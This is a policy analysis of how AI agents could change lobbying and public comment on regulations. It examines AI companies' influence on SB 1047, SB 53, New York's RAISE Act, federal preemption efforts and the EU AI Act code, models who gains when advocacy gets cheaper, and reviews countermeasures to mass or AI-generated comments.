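For federal rules, the evidence suggests companies have little reason to use AI agents for mass comments. Balla and colleagues found that form letters mattered less than sophisticated comments, and Judge-Lord found that the campaigns behind form letters had little direct effect. AI can make every letter different, but different wording doesn't give officials new facts or legal arguments. A campaign could still work indirectly if it persuaded members of Congress to contact the agency, or if the officials were elected or answered to voters, as on the South Coast air board. Nobody has measured whether AI-written letters do this better than form letters.

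Substantive comments offer a larger potential gain, but its size is very uncertain. Fan and Yao's comparison within rulemakings gives a rough upper range. If EPA would otherwise have a 51.5 per cent chance of revising an obligation, they estimate that the chance rises to about 62 per cent when five or more commenters address it. The plausible range around that central estimate is 47 to 75 per cent, which includes no effect. The estimate also doesn't measure whether EPA revised the obligation as commenters wanted.

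Agents cannot easily produce the five commenters either. A company that files fifty comments under its own name is still one commenter. Maraam Dwidar found that agencies respond especially to coalitions of diverse organisations, the Niskanen Center reports. Agents could make a coalition easier to coordinate, but the other members still have to agree.

Agents could, however, comment on parts of a rule that everyone else ignores. Spangher and colleagues asked several models to comment on proposals from 558 dockets. The models addressed between 78 and 99 per cent of the provisions in a proposal, while human commenters addressed 46 per cent. A company could use agents to contest obscure definitions and reporting duties that its opponents had no time to read.

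Those comments were less impressive in quality. Only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' claims matched a real commenter's claim. Less than 1 per cent of GPT-5-mini's claims drew on experience, and 60 per cent were about procedure, compared with 16 per cent of human claims. The best model in the test was GPT-5, which current models far surpass. Models also score higher on the test for repeating what people said, so a good objection that nobody else had thought of would lower a model's score.

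The test's finding that information helps agents more than instructions probably still holds. Telling GPT-5 to write as a union or a company raised its share of matching claims only from 18.1 to 20.3 per cent, while giving it facts from earlier comments raised the share to 24.7 per cent. A company that supplies its own costs and test results can expect much better comments than one that only asks for an objection. Adding citations takes almost no effort, so a business could soon match the universities in Tran and colleagues' table without having any better evidence.

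The earlier estimate of a lobbying campaign's costs was $10,000 for a consultant's comment and $1,025 for an AI draft with two hours of review. At those prices, the $500,000 that bought 50 consultant comments would buy about 490 AI-drafted ones. If each of the original 50 had a 4 per cent chance of winning a change, which is purely a guess, the company would win two changes on average. If the additional comments were just as good, it would win almost 20, but it was probably already commenting where its arguments were strongest. If the additional comments were a tenth as likely to succeed, it would win fewer than four, which is still nearly double.

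That calculation assumes there is a proposed rule to change, but many of the AI dockets are only requests for information. The research on transportation rules suggests that commenters can have a strong influence at that early stage. That is also when it would be hardest to show that a comment had worked.

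## What AI companies asked for and what the rules became

The studies of comments pool hundreds of rules, but only a handful of big fights over AI regulation have produced a result, so they can be examined one at a time. Most took place in legislatures. Companies set out what they wanted in letters, and the successive versions of each bill show how much of it they got.

### SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed

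In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure, cause mass casualties or make weapons of mass destruction, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

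Google told legislators that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. Meta argued that it would discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that it would create unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles. OpenAI (2024) also opposed the bill and proposed no amendments, arguing that dangers such as biological weapons were national security matters that the federal government should handle.

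In a letter on 23 July, Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if legislators made 15 changes. Wiener amended the bill three weeks later. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* summarises the new text for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. The comparison below sets nine of Anthropic's requests against the amended bill.

| Anthropic's request | Bill after the August amendments |
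|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, though an existing agency took over its main duties |
| Let courts consider the quality of a company's safety plan when judging whether it took reasonable care | Added |
| Drop a uniform pricing rule for computing power and models | Dropped |
| Drop references to perjury and criminal penalties | Dropped |
| Limit enforcement before any harm to missing or false safety plans and imminent catastrophes | Partly: fines only for harm or imminent risk, but the attorney general could still seek court orders earlier |
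| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million, or 10 per cent of the original cost if greater, on adapting a model | Partly: a flat $10 million |
| Remove whistleblower duties that reach contractors | Partly: narrowed |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Kept |
| Allow 15 days, not 72 hours, to report a safety incident | Kept at 72 hours |

In a follow-up letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Platformer's article *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law* reports that Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others. Wiener's account is better evidence of influence than matching text in a docket because he changed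 the bill and explained why.

Others besides Anthropic asked for changes. Calvin credits both start-ups and larger companies with the end of the pricing rule, and the limit on adapting models was a response to complaints from open-source developers. Some changes went against the companies. The August amendments made the state's rules for auditors binding. In June, a committee had recommended wider whistleblower protection, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google publicly called for it.

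One of the successful complaints was misleading. Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 start-up founders, warning that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their products. The clause they objected to punished lying to the state about a model's design or testing. Wiener disputed the claim but removed the clause.

Four days after the amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still found substantial problems with the bill. Eight California Democrats in Congress had asked Newsom to veto it. JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024) reports that the state Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15 and that Elon Musk, who owns the AI developer xAI, supported it. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

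Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly match the companies' arguments. He rejected OpenAI's main point, that California had no role in addressing national security risks from AI (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. But like Google and Meta, he worried about curtailing innovation, and he opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He could have wanted to keep those companies in the state even if none of them had lobbied him.

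### SB 53, the law that followed

Newsom's objection to regulating models by size looks weaker given that he signed SB 53 in September 2025. That bill, also by Wiener, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The two bills differ mainly in what they require of companies above the threshold.

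Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Much of this resembles Anthropic's letter of July 2024, in which the company asked that developers publish a plan, decide its contents themselves, and face penalties mainly for not following it or lying about it. The resemblance extends to the 15-day deadline, which Wiener had refused in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed.

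Anthropic proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe if a poor safety plan contributed to it, but SB 53 creates no such liability. Before the final vote, legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. But SB 53 lets the state accept federal standards only for incident reporting, and only if they are substantially equivalent or stricter.

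The best rival explanation is that Wiener rebuilt his bill around the advice of an expert group that Newsom commissioned after the veto. One of the group's leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor and former Google Cloud scientist who had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Anthropic and the experts may simply have agreed. Several developers had also already published safety frameworks, which gave legislators a ready-made model.

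That model suits the companies that wrote it. Anthropic told the Assembly that its own policy was a reasonable burden for a company rich enough to train such models, and complained to Newsom that some competitors had no policy or a vague one. SB 53 makes those competitors catch up, but it also gives the public binding requirements, which a voluntary policy cannot. Wiener argued for compulsion in 2024 because nobody knew who would run these companies in five years or what profit pressures they would face.

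### New York's RAISE Act as passed and as signed

New York allows a clearer comparison because there are two versions of the same law. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. The maximum penalty would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

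Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing much of the text with language modelled on SB 53. She signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it, which they did in 2026. The amended law has no release ban and cuts the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's, and creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

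Even the original $30 million was only 0.3 per cent of annual revenue for a developer making $10 billion a year. Losing the release ban probably mattered more, since a court could have used it to stop a product.

Trade groups and investors had lobbied against the bill. In November 2025 Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, said it would oppose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was running for Congress. Hochul had her own reasons to want one standard across New York and California, and she also has to deal with large employers and a hostile White House. No published letter ties a particular cut to a particular company, as Anthropic's letter does in California.

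### The attempt to override state laws

OpenAI had complained in its letter on SB 1047 about a patchwork of state laws. In March 2025, when the White House requested public input on an AI action plan, OpenAI and Google made a similar case and asked for federal relief from state rules. In May, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

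The vote was a heavy defeat for the companies that wanted the proposal. State officials from both parties had objected, as had Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so AI companies were themselves divided. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the vote as the end of weeks of intense debate, but supporters kept pushing for the proposal afterward.

| When | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nov–Dec 2025 | Override attached to the annual defence bill | Congress passed the bill without it |
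| Dec 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states | In force, but it cancelled no state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for a national standard | Changed no law |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act, with a three-year override | Critics on several sides |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal rules | Still a proposal in late November |
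| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, with an override in three areas | Not passed |

The attempt to block state AI laws through the defence bill shows the limits of industry access. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes a powerful coalition of tech companies backed by the White House's AI chief. President Trump had also joined the push on social media, according to Alvarez (2025) in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, a report for the Center for American Progress, which opposes blocking state laws. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, still concluded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure.

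The industry argued that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government money. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated the savings at $600 billion between 2026 and 2035, S&P Global (2025) reported. The savings would come from cheaper procurement and from extra tax revenue in an AI productivity boom. The estimate therefore depends on how much state laws would slow the boom, and few of those laws had taken effect at the time.

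Trump signed the executive order nine days after Scalise's remark. It told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Campaign Legal Center describes the administration's policies as a return on the donations the industry began making in late 2024. But the Republican platform of July 2024 had promised to repeal President Biden's order on AI on the grounds that it stifled innovation, so the party was leaning towards lighter rules before those donations began.

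The order has done less than its wording suggests. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that a president has no power to eliminate state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Illinois passed a safety bill for the most advanced models. Private pressure may matter more. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* lists direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah among the administration's main tactics.

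Colorado did weaken its 2024 law, which set duties for AI that helps to decide on jobs, loans and housing. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. Butler's group said that the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuit put strong pressure on the state, but Polis had asked legislators to revise the law on the day he signed it in 2024, and they had already postponed it. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had supported California's SB 1047, which dealt with catastrophes, so he does not oppose all state AI rules.

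The White House framework of March 2026 proposed protecting developers from lawsuits and creating no new regulator, and the tech industry praised it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Congress has not adopted it. The law firm Morgan Lewis told companies to prepare for overlapping state and federal requirements in *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).

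The next proposals placed more requirements on developers. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that combined a three-year override of state laws with duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblowers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described opposition from industry and labour groups as well.

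Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept an override. Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to back a bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It would therefore be a mistake to credit lobbyists with her support.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte introduced on 23 July, would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. State rules for businesses that use AI and state protections for children would stand. The three areas are close to what SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover, so the bill's effect on those laws would depend largely on whether a court read "new" to include laws that states had already passed.

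The bill would also constrain developers by letting a cabinet secretary restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The maximum penalty for a single day's violation would be more than three times New York's.

By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. The November elections then changed both sides' bargaining positions. Democrats will hold both chambers from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). On 19 November, Trahan proposed floor preemption, under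 which federal law overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place. That would preserve much of the patchwork of state laws that companies have been trying to remove.

As of early December 2026, the industry's election spending has not produced the single national framework that most donors wanted. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its own contribution for policy education only.

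### The European Union's code and its delays

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in several drafts between late 2024 and July 2025. The code explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues write that the code was weakened at each stage until protections for human rights became optional.

Companies pressed for a lighter code. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, called a draft unworkable in February 2025, and developers met the experts in workshops that other participants could not join. The US government also objected to the code. The Act limits what a code can demand, because it reserves the strictest duties for models with "systemic risk". Meta still disliked the final code and refused to sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, while xAI accepted only the safety chapter.

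The later delays concern a different part of the Act, the duties for high-risk systems such as software that screens job applicants. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, publicly asked the Commission for a two-year pause. The Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying the duties for most of these systems by up to 16 months. In 2026 the Parliament and governments agreed to later dates. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the law.

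The delay could also have a less sinister explanation. The standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow, and several governments had also asked for more time. Enforcing the rules before the standards were ready would have hurt small firms most. The fact that the standards were late does not show that industry engineers on the committees stalled.

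The companies did not get a pause on enforcement for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from their developers, test the models, order a company to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million, a different order of magnitude from any fine in California or New York.

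### Which cases look like capture

Carpenter and Moss's test requires intent, a loss to the public, and that the companies helped cause that loss. Intent is easy to show in most of these cases because companies put their aims in signed letters. The table covers the other two requirements.

| Case | Did the public lose something? | Did companies plausibly cause it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 amendments | Disputed, since the safety duties survived | Yes, in good part | Not shown |
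| SB 1047 veto | A year without a law | Partly; members of Congress also asked | Possible |
| SB 53 | No, since California had no such law | Partly; experts advised the same | Not shown |
| RAISE Act amendments | The release ban and most of the fines | Probably, but no document proves it | Possible |
| Ten-year ban on state laws | No, the Senate removed it | They failed | Not shown |
| Executive order | Little so far | Partly; the party already leaned that way | Possible |
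| Colorado's rewrite | Testing duties | Partly; the governor had doubts from the start | Possible |
| EU code of practice | Firm protection of human rights | Partly; the US government also pressed | Possible |
| EU delays | Earlier protection from high-risk systems | Partly; standards were late | Possible |

None of them meets the standard for "supported". The RAISE Act comes closest, because the legislature's original text provides a benchmark for the public interest that does not depend on a researcher's opinion. But the legislature later approved the weaker version, and its members may have preferred a modest law to a veto.

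The state cases have a common direction, which the test also requires. Liability, release bans and large fines disappeared, and disclosure remained. This pattern is stronger evidence of capture than any one case, but it would be weak capture at most, because people in California and New York now have protections they lacked in 2024.

In all these fights, the recorded influence came from people using money, access and argument. Executives and policy staff signed the letters, a super PAC targeted a sponsor, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane shared a conference panel with Obernolte while Obernolte's bill was pending. Agents may have done some of the work unseen, because a signature does not show who drafted a letter and no law required companies to disclose whether they used AI. An agent could now produce a list like Anthropic's 15 changes in minutes. But Wiener probably took that list seriously because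 it came with the possible support of a leading developer when most of the others wanted his bill to fail.

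## Who gains when lobbying becomes cheaper

AI agents make the expertise needed to write comments and amendments much cheaper, but people disagree about who gains. Small groups may catch up with companies, since a charity that could never pay a consultant $10,000 for a technical comment might find $1,000 for an AI draft that a person has checked. Or companies may pull further ahead, since they can run more agents, give them better data and pass the results to officials they already know. Nay thought cheap drafting might help small groups most, but added that campaign donations arguably matter more than anything a language model writes.

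Which conclusion is right depends on whether costs fall equally for both sides, and on what it costs to take part at all.

### A company against a charity

In the economist Gordon Tullock's 1980 contest model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. A company that filed 30 of the 40 comments on a rule would have a 75 per cent chance of winning. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón also interprets the share as a compromise, with the rule ending up three-quarters of the way towards what the company wanted.

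Suppose a company stands to gain V₁ if it wins and pays c₁ for each comment, while a charity on the other side stands to gain V₂ and pays c₂. They file G₁ and G₂ comments. Each extra comment raises a side's chance by less than the one before, so each side stops when the next comment would cost more than it adds. The company stops where V₁ × G₂ / (G₁ + G₂)² = c₁, and the charity where V₂ × G₁ / (G₁ + G₂)² = c₂. Dividing one equation by the other gives the ratio of their comments, G₁/G₂ = (V₁/c₁) / (V₂/c₂). The company therefore wins with probability

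(V₁/c₁) / (V₁/c₁ + V₂/c₂).

In this hypothetical example, a company has $10 million at stake, a charity has $1 million at stake, and the cost of a comment falls from $10,000 to $1,000.

| Whose costs fall tenfold | Company's chance | Company spends | Charity spends | Comments filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 91% | $826,000 | $83,000 | 91 |
| Both sides' | 91% | $826,000 | $83,000 | 909 |
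| The company's only | 99% | $98,000 | $9,800 | 99 |
| The charity's only | 50% | $2.5 million | $250,000 | 500 |

When lobbying costs fall for both sides, neither gains. They spend as much as before, and the agency has to read ten times as many comments.

The levelling argument holds only if the charity's costs fall further than the company's, which could happen. A company's lawyers may insist on checking every line because a false statement to a regulator could be expensive, while a charity with less to lose may check less. A charity that had no consultant before also saves more than a company with lawyers on staff. But a company can give its agents private data that the charity lacks.

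### The cost of taking part

Before filing anything, a group has to learn how the process works, find out who is drafting the rule and decide what it wants. This work is the same whether the group files one comment or a hundred.

In Tullock's model, a side's expected gain after paying for its comments is its stake times the square of its chance of winning. For the charity that is $1 million × (1/11)², or about $8,300. If taking part costs $50,000, the charity stays out, and the company wins with a token effort. If it costs $5,000, the charity enters and expects to gain about $3,300. The price of a comment doesn't affect this result, so only a lower cost of taking part can bring the charity in, not cheaper comments for both sides.

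The charity would probably lose, but its entry would still leave the company about $1.7 million worse off, because the company would have to spend $826,000 and its chance of winning would fall from near certainty to 91 per cent.

The charity's decision also depends on how officials respond to extra effort. *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues, 2013) discusses versions of the model in which effort is raised to a power. With a power of one half, four times the effort carries only twice the weight. The company's chance of winning then falls to 76 per cent, and the charity can expect to gain about $149,000, enough to justify a $50,000 entry cost. With a power of 1.1, the charity would gain nothing by competing. A power below one seems more realistic for comments on federal rules, because an agency has to answer an argument only once however often a company repeats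 it, which helps a small group with one good objection.

The best evidence on entry costs comes from companies. *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra, 2013) followed 3,260 listed US firms from 1998 to 2006. Only 10 per cent ever lobbied the federal government. A firm that lobbied one year had a 92 per cent chance of lobbying the next, and in a typical year 96 per cent of the money came from firms that had lobbied the year before. A firm might keep lobbying simply because it stays large or regulated. But after adjusting for size, research spending and other lasting differences between firms, the study found that having lobbied the year before still raised the probability of lobbying by 44 to 65 percentage points, depending on the method.

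They also studied the sharp drop in 2004 in the annual limit on H-1B visas, which let US employers hire skilled foreign workers. The drop gave many firms a reason to start lobbying. Firms that already lobbied on other subjects began lobbying on immigration, but firms that had never lobbied did not start, even when they depended heavily on the visas.

The median firm spent $74,000 in its first year of lobbying and about $200,000 annually after that. The $74,000 includes the lobbying itself as well as the cost of entry, but it suggests that $50,000 is not an absurd guess for the entry cost alone. That cost could be lower for a small charity, because commenting on a rule doesn't require a registered lobbyist.

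The entry costs that Kerr and colleagues list include finding and briefing lobbyists, setting an agenda, researching allies and opponents, learning the rules, and building trust with policymakers. An agent could do much of the research in an afternoon and explain the procedure to a charity step by step. It can't build trust, which the researchers say grows over years of contact. Agents therefore probably cut the entry cost most for written comments and least for lobbying Congress.

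Cheaper entry could also attract more companies. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) finds that when a contest has many possible entrants of different kinds and entry costs are small enough, only the most efficient kind enters. Suppose a second company with $10 million at stake joins the contest because it wants a different wording from the first. The two companies will spend $5 million between them, and the charity's first dollar would raise its expected gain by only 20 cents. The charity will spend nothing unless its own stake exceeds $5 million. If both companies want the same wording, this result does not apply, because they are on the same side and each may leave the lobbying to the other.

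### What the model leaves out

Tullock's contest has one prize, but companies fight over many rules at once. A company that spends $50,000 to set up a lobbying operation and uses it in 50 dockets pays $1,000 per docket, while a charity that cares about only one docket pays the full $50,000 for it. Companies do reuse their operations this way. In Kerr and colleagues' data, 60 per cent of the firms that lobbied in two consecutive years changed the set of issues they reported.

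The example also treats the charity as one body with $1 million at stake. If that sum is really $100 each for 10,000 people, each may leave the work to the others, as Olson warned. Corchón shows that if each unit of effort costs the same and people contribute voluntarily, the group tries only as hard as its most motivated member would alone. Ten thousand people with $100 each would then put in as much effort as one person with $100, and their chance against the company would be about one in 100,000. A charity with paid staff and regular donors has partly solved this problem, but the example assumes it has solved it fully.

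Being larger helps a group when each person's work gets harder the more they do. A thousand volunteers who write one letter each will tire less than ten who write a hundred each, so in Corchón's model a larger group puts in more total effort than a smaller one whose members care equally. But an agent's hundredth letter costs the same as its first, so agents may take away one of the few advantages that large groups have.

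Officials also have opinions before anyone lobbies them. Corchón describes a version of the contest in which officials favour one side from the start. If the two sides have equal stakes and costs, they spend equal amounts and the odds don't change. This may partly explain why the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws that rich companies wanted, a result that would be hard to predict from their budgets.

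The model also assumes that officials weigh everything they receive. Suppose an agency's staff have time for only 91 of the 909 comments. If they choose at random, they will see about ten from the company for each one from the charity. If they start with the senders they recognise, they may not get to the charity's comments at all. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaign adviser, told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments people submit, "the less credible all comments in general will become". This loss of credibility hurts a well-known company less than it hurts a charity that officials have never heard of.

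### What connections are worth

Economists have estimated how much a lobbyist's connections are worth. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had worked for a US senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyist's revenue fell by 24 per cent, immediately and for a long time. The lobbyist's knowledge of policy had not changed, so the drop measures the value of the connection. It was larger when the senator had been more powerful. A 2010 column by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues gave an earlier estimate of 20 per cent, or $177,000 a year.

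The other 76 per cent of the revenue isn't all payment for expertise, because a former Senate aide also knows other senators, their staff and party officials. Clients may also overestimate what a connection achieves. The study shows what they paid for but can't show whether a bill changed as a result.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, found evidence that both connections and expertise matter in lobbying. When a politician moved to a new committee, lobbyists with ties to that politician followed, often into subjects they had not worked on. Lobbyists who relied only on expertise would have no reason to do this. But some experts got a hearing from politicians of the opposite party, which suggests that knowledge matters too. Lobbyists earned extra money for connections more consistently than for expertise.

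The contest model can include connections by giving one side's effort more weight. If officials give a connected company's filing twice the weight of an unconnected charity's, the company's chance of winning rises from 91 to 95 per cent. A tenfold cost advantage for the charity, which would otherwise give it even odds, would then give it only a one-in-three chance.

If agents make good analysis available to everyone, clients will have less reason to pay for it and more reason to pay for access. Both studies concern Congress, though. In agency rulemaking, Carpenter and colleagues found that the quality of comments explained more of wealthy organisations' success than lobbying spending did, so agents could narrow the gap between wealthy organisations and small groups more there than in Congress. But the biggest fights over AI rules so far have mostly taken place in legislatures.

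### Whether ordinary people file more

There is good evidence that people without lawyers or lobbyists now use AI to deal with government. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, collected 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or length of submissions. Most involved ordinary people acting in good faith, and in 87 per cent of cases AI's main contribution was making text easy to produce. The researchers considered 2,288 services and kept only cases where someone had publicly attributed the surge to AI, so the collection can't show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed.

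Better data are available for the federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (2026) compares US civil cases from before and after generative AI became widely available. The share filed by plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3 to 16.9 per cent. The average number of these cases per quarter rose by 55 per cent, while the number filed by lawyers fell by 3 per cent. Other things also changed over those years, but a general rise in litigation would have increased the number filed by lawyers too.

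Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency that forwards them to banks and other financial companies, have grown even faster. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives about 1.66 million for 2023, 3.19 million for 2024 and 6.64 million for 2025. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) cites research by Sang and Bae, which found that consumers were increasingly using ChatGPT to write complaints.

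People disagree about what caused the rise in complaints. The CFPB blames "bad actors" who use language models and AI agents to send duplicate and spurious complaints, and it says the system is misused by credit repair firms, which charge people to get bad entries removed from their credit records. Experts quoted in American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* (2025) pointed to payment scams and to publicity about the administration's attempt to dismantle the bureau. Scams can't explain much of the rise, because all the complaints about money transfers and virtual currencies in 2025 came to about 103,000, equal to 3 per cent of that year's increase. Credit reporting accounted for 88 per cent of complaints.

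The bureau's own figures don't fully support its explanation either. Companies returned about 533,000 complaints, roughly 9 per cent of those they received, as suspected fraud or the work of an unauthorised third party. A single credit reporting company made most of these returns. In 40 per cent of credit reporting complaints, the company gave some relief other than money, such as correcting a record. Many of the people named in the complaints therefore seem to have got some relief, though firms that charge for filing may also have made money.

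An increase in filings doesn't always bring a higher success rate. Some German social courts, which handle benefit disputes, had a 55 per cent rise in caseload in 2025 and attributed most of it to AI. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to succeed.

These people also had a personal reason to file. Someone who disputes a credit record or a refused benefit keeps the whole gain, whereas someone who comments on an AI safety rule shares it with everyone else. The British service that Planning Magazine describes is closer to lobbying. It lets a resident register an objection to housing projects and automatically sends it to every project under review. Residents who strongly oppose building nearby probably gain most from it, while the people who would have lived in the new homes have no reason to know that a consultation is open. Easier filing can therefore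 help ordinary people and still favour those who already care most.

The flood can also leave poorer people worse off if governments respond by making it harder to file, as they did in 14 of Schmitz and colleagues' 84 cases. A company will barely notice a fee or an extra identity check, but either could stop a person on a low income from filing. After the CFPB announced changes to its complaint system in 2026, the National Consumer Law Center objected that the added "friction" would discourage genuine complaints, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

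### Whether AI developers have an edge of their own

Schmitz and colleagues point out that the most capable agents are paid services, which could favour wealthier users. AI developers are in an even better position because they pay the cost of computing instead of the retail price and can use a new model before anyone outside the company can buy it.

Cheap computing alone would give AI developers little advantage. At the prices assumed earlier, a comment costs $25 in model use and $1,000 in a consultant's time to review it. If a developer paid only a quarter of the retail price for model use, its cost per comment would fall from $1,025 to about $1,006, and its chance against the charity would rise from 90.9 to 91.1 per cent. The discount makes a large difference only if nobody reviews the comments. The developer would then pay $6.25 per comment while the charity paid $25, and the developer's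 chance would be almost 98 per cent. A developer that already employs reviewers might be tempted to skip the review, but it would risk its reputation with officials who will regulate it for years.

An unreleased model could be worth more because it could save people time. If its drafts needed one hour of review instead of two, a comment would cost the developer $525, and its chance would rise to 95 per cent. The model might also find an objection that public models miss, and a head start of a few months would cover a normal comment period. But models that anyone can buy may already be good enough for most of this work, in which case a better one would add little.

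Developers would have less of an edge over one another than over other groups, and they don't all want the same rules. When Anthropic and OpenAI's president fund opposite sides of a fight over state laws, both sides may have access to unreleased models. Charities and small software firms don't have that access, though a developer on their side could do the work for them.

Nobody has published evidence that a developer has used an unreleased model for lobbying, and lobbying reports could easily mislead anyone looking for it. In the contest where only the company's costs fall, the charity almost gives up, and the company's chance of winning rises to 99 per cent even though its spending drops from $826,000 to $98,000. A reader of its quarterly reports would see the drop in spending and take it for a loss of interest.

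## Countermeasures to unequal automated advocacy

Forged comments and unequal expertise are separate problems, and a measure that fixes one may not fix the other. An identity check stops a campaign from filing comments in voters' names without their consent, but it doesn't stop a company from filing fifty expert objections under its own name. Governments have tried many of the possible measures, mostly before AI agents existed. The measures target the comment file, the public record of lobbying, the capacity of agencies and small groups, or the AI services.

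### Protecting the comment file

The main federal advice is a June 2021 recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. ACUS advised agencies to use software to group near-identical letters, to encourage campaigns to send one letter with many signatures, and to consider posting a single sample of each form letter. It also advised them to label comments they know to be computer-generated, store those comments separately, use a test that blocks bots, and give people a way to report comments falsely submitted in their names. ACUS can only advise, so agencies are not required to follow the recommendation.

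A draft went further and would have had agencies limit some types of comment, but the drafting committee postponed its vote after more than 80 groups, including Free Press and Public Knowledge, raised concerns, according to Communications Daily's *Panel Delays Recommending Agencies Limit Some Comments* (2021). Advocacy groups had good reason to worry, because public interest groups ran most of the mass campaigns in Judge-Lord's data, and a cap on form letters would have restricted them more than companies.

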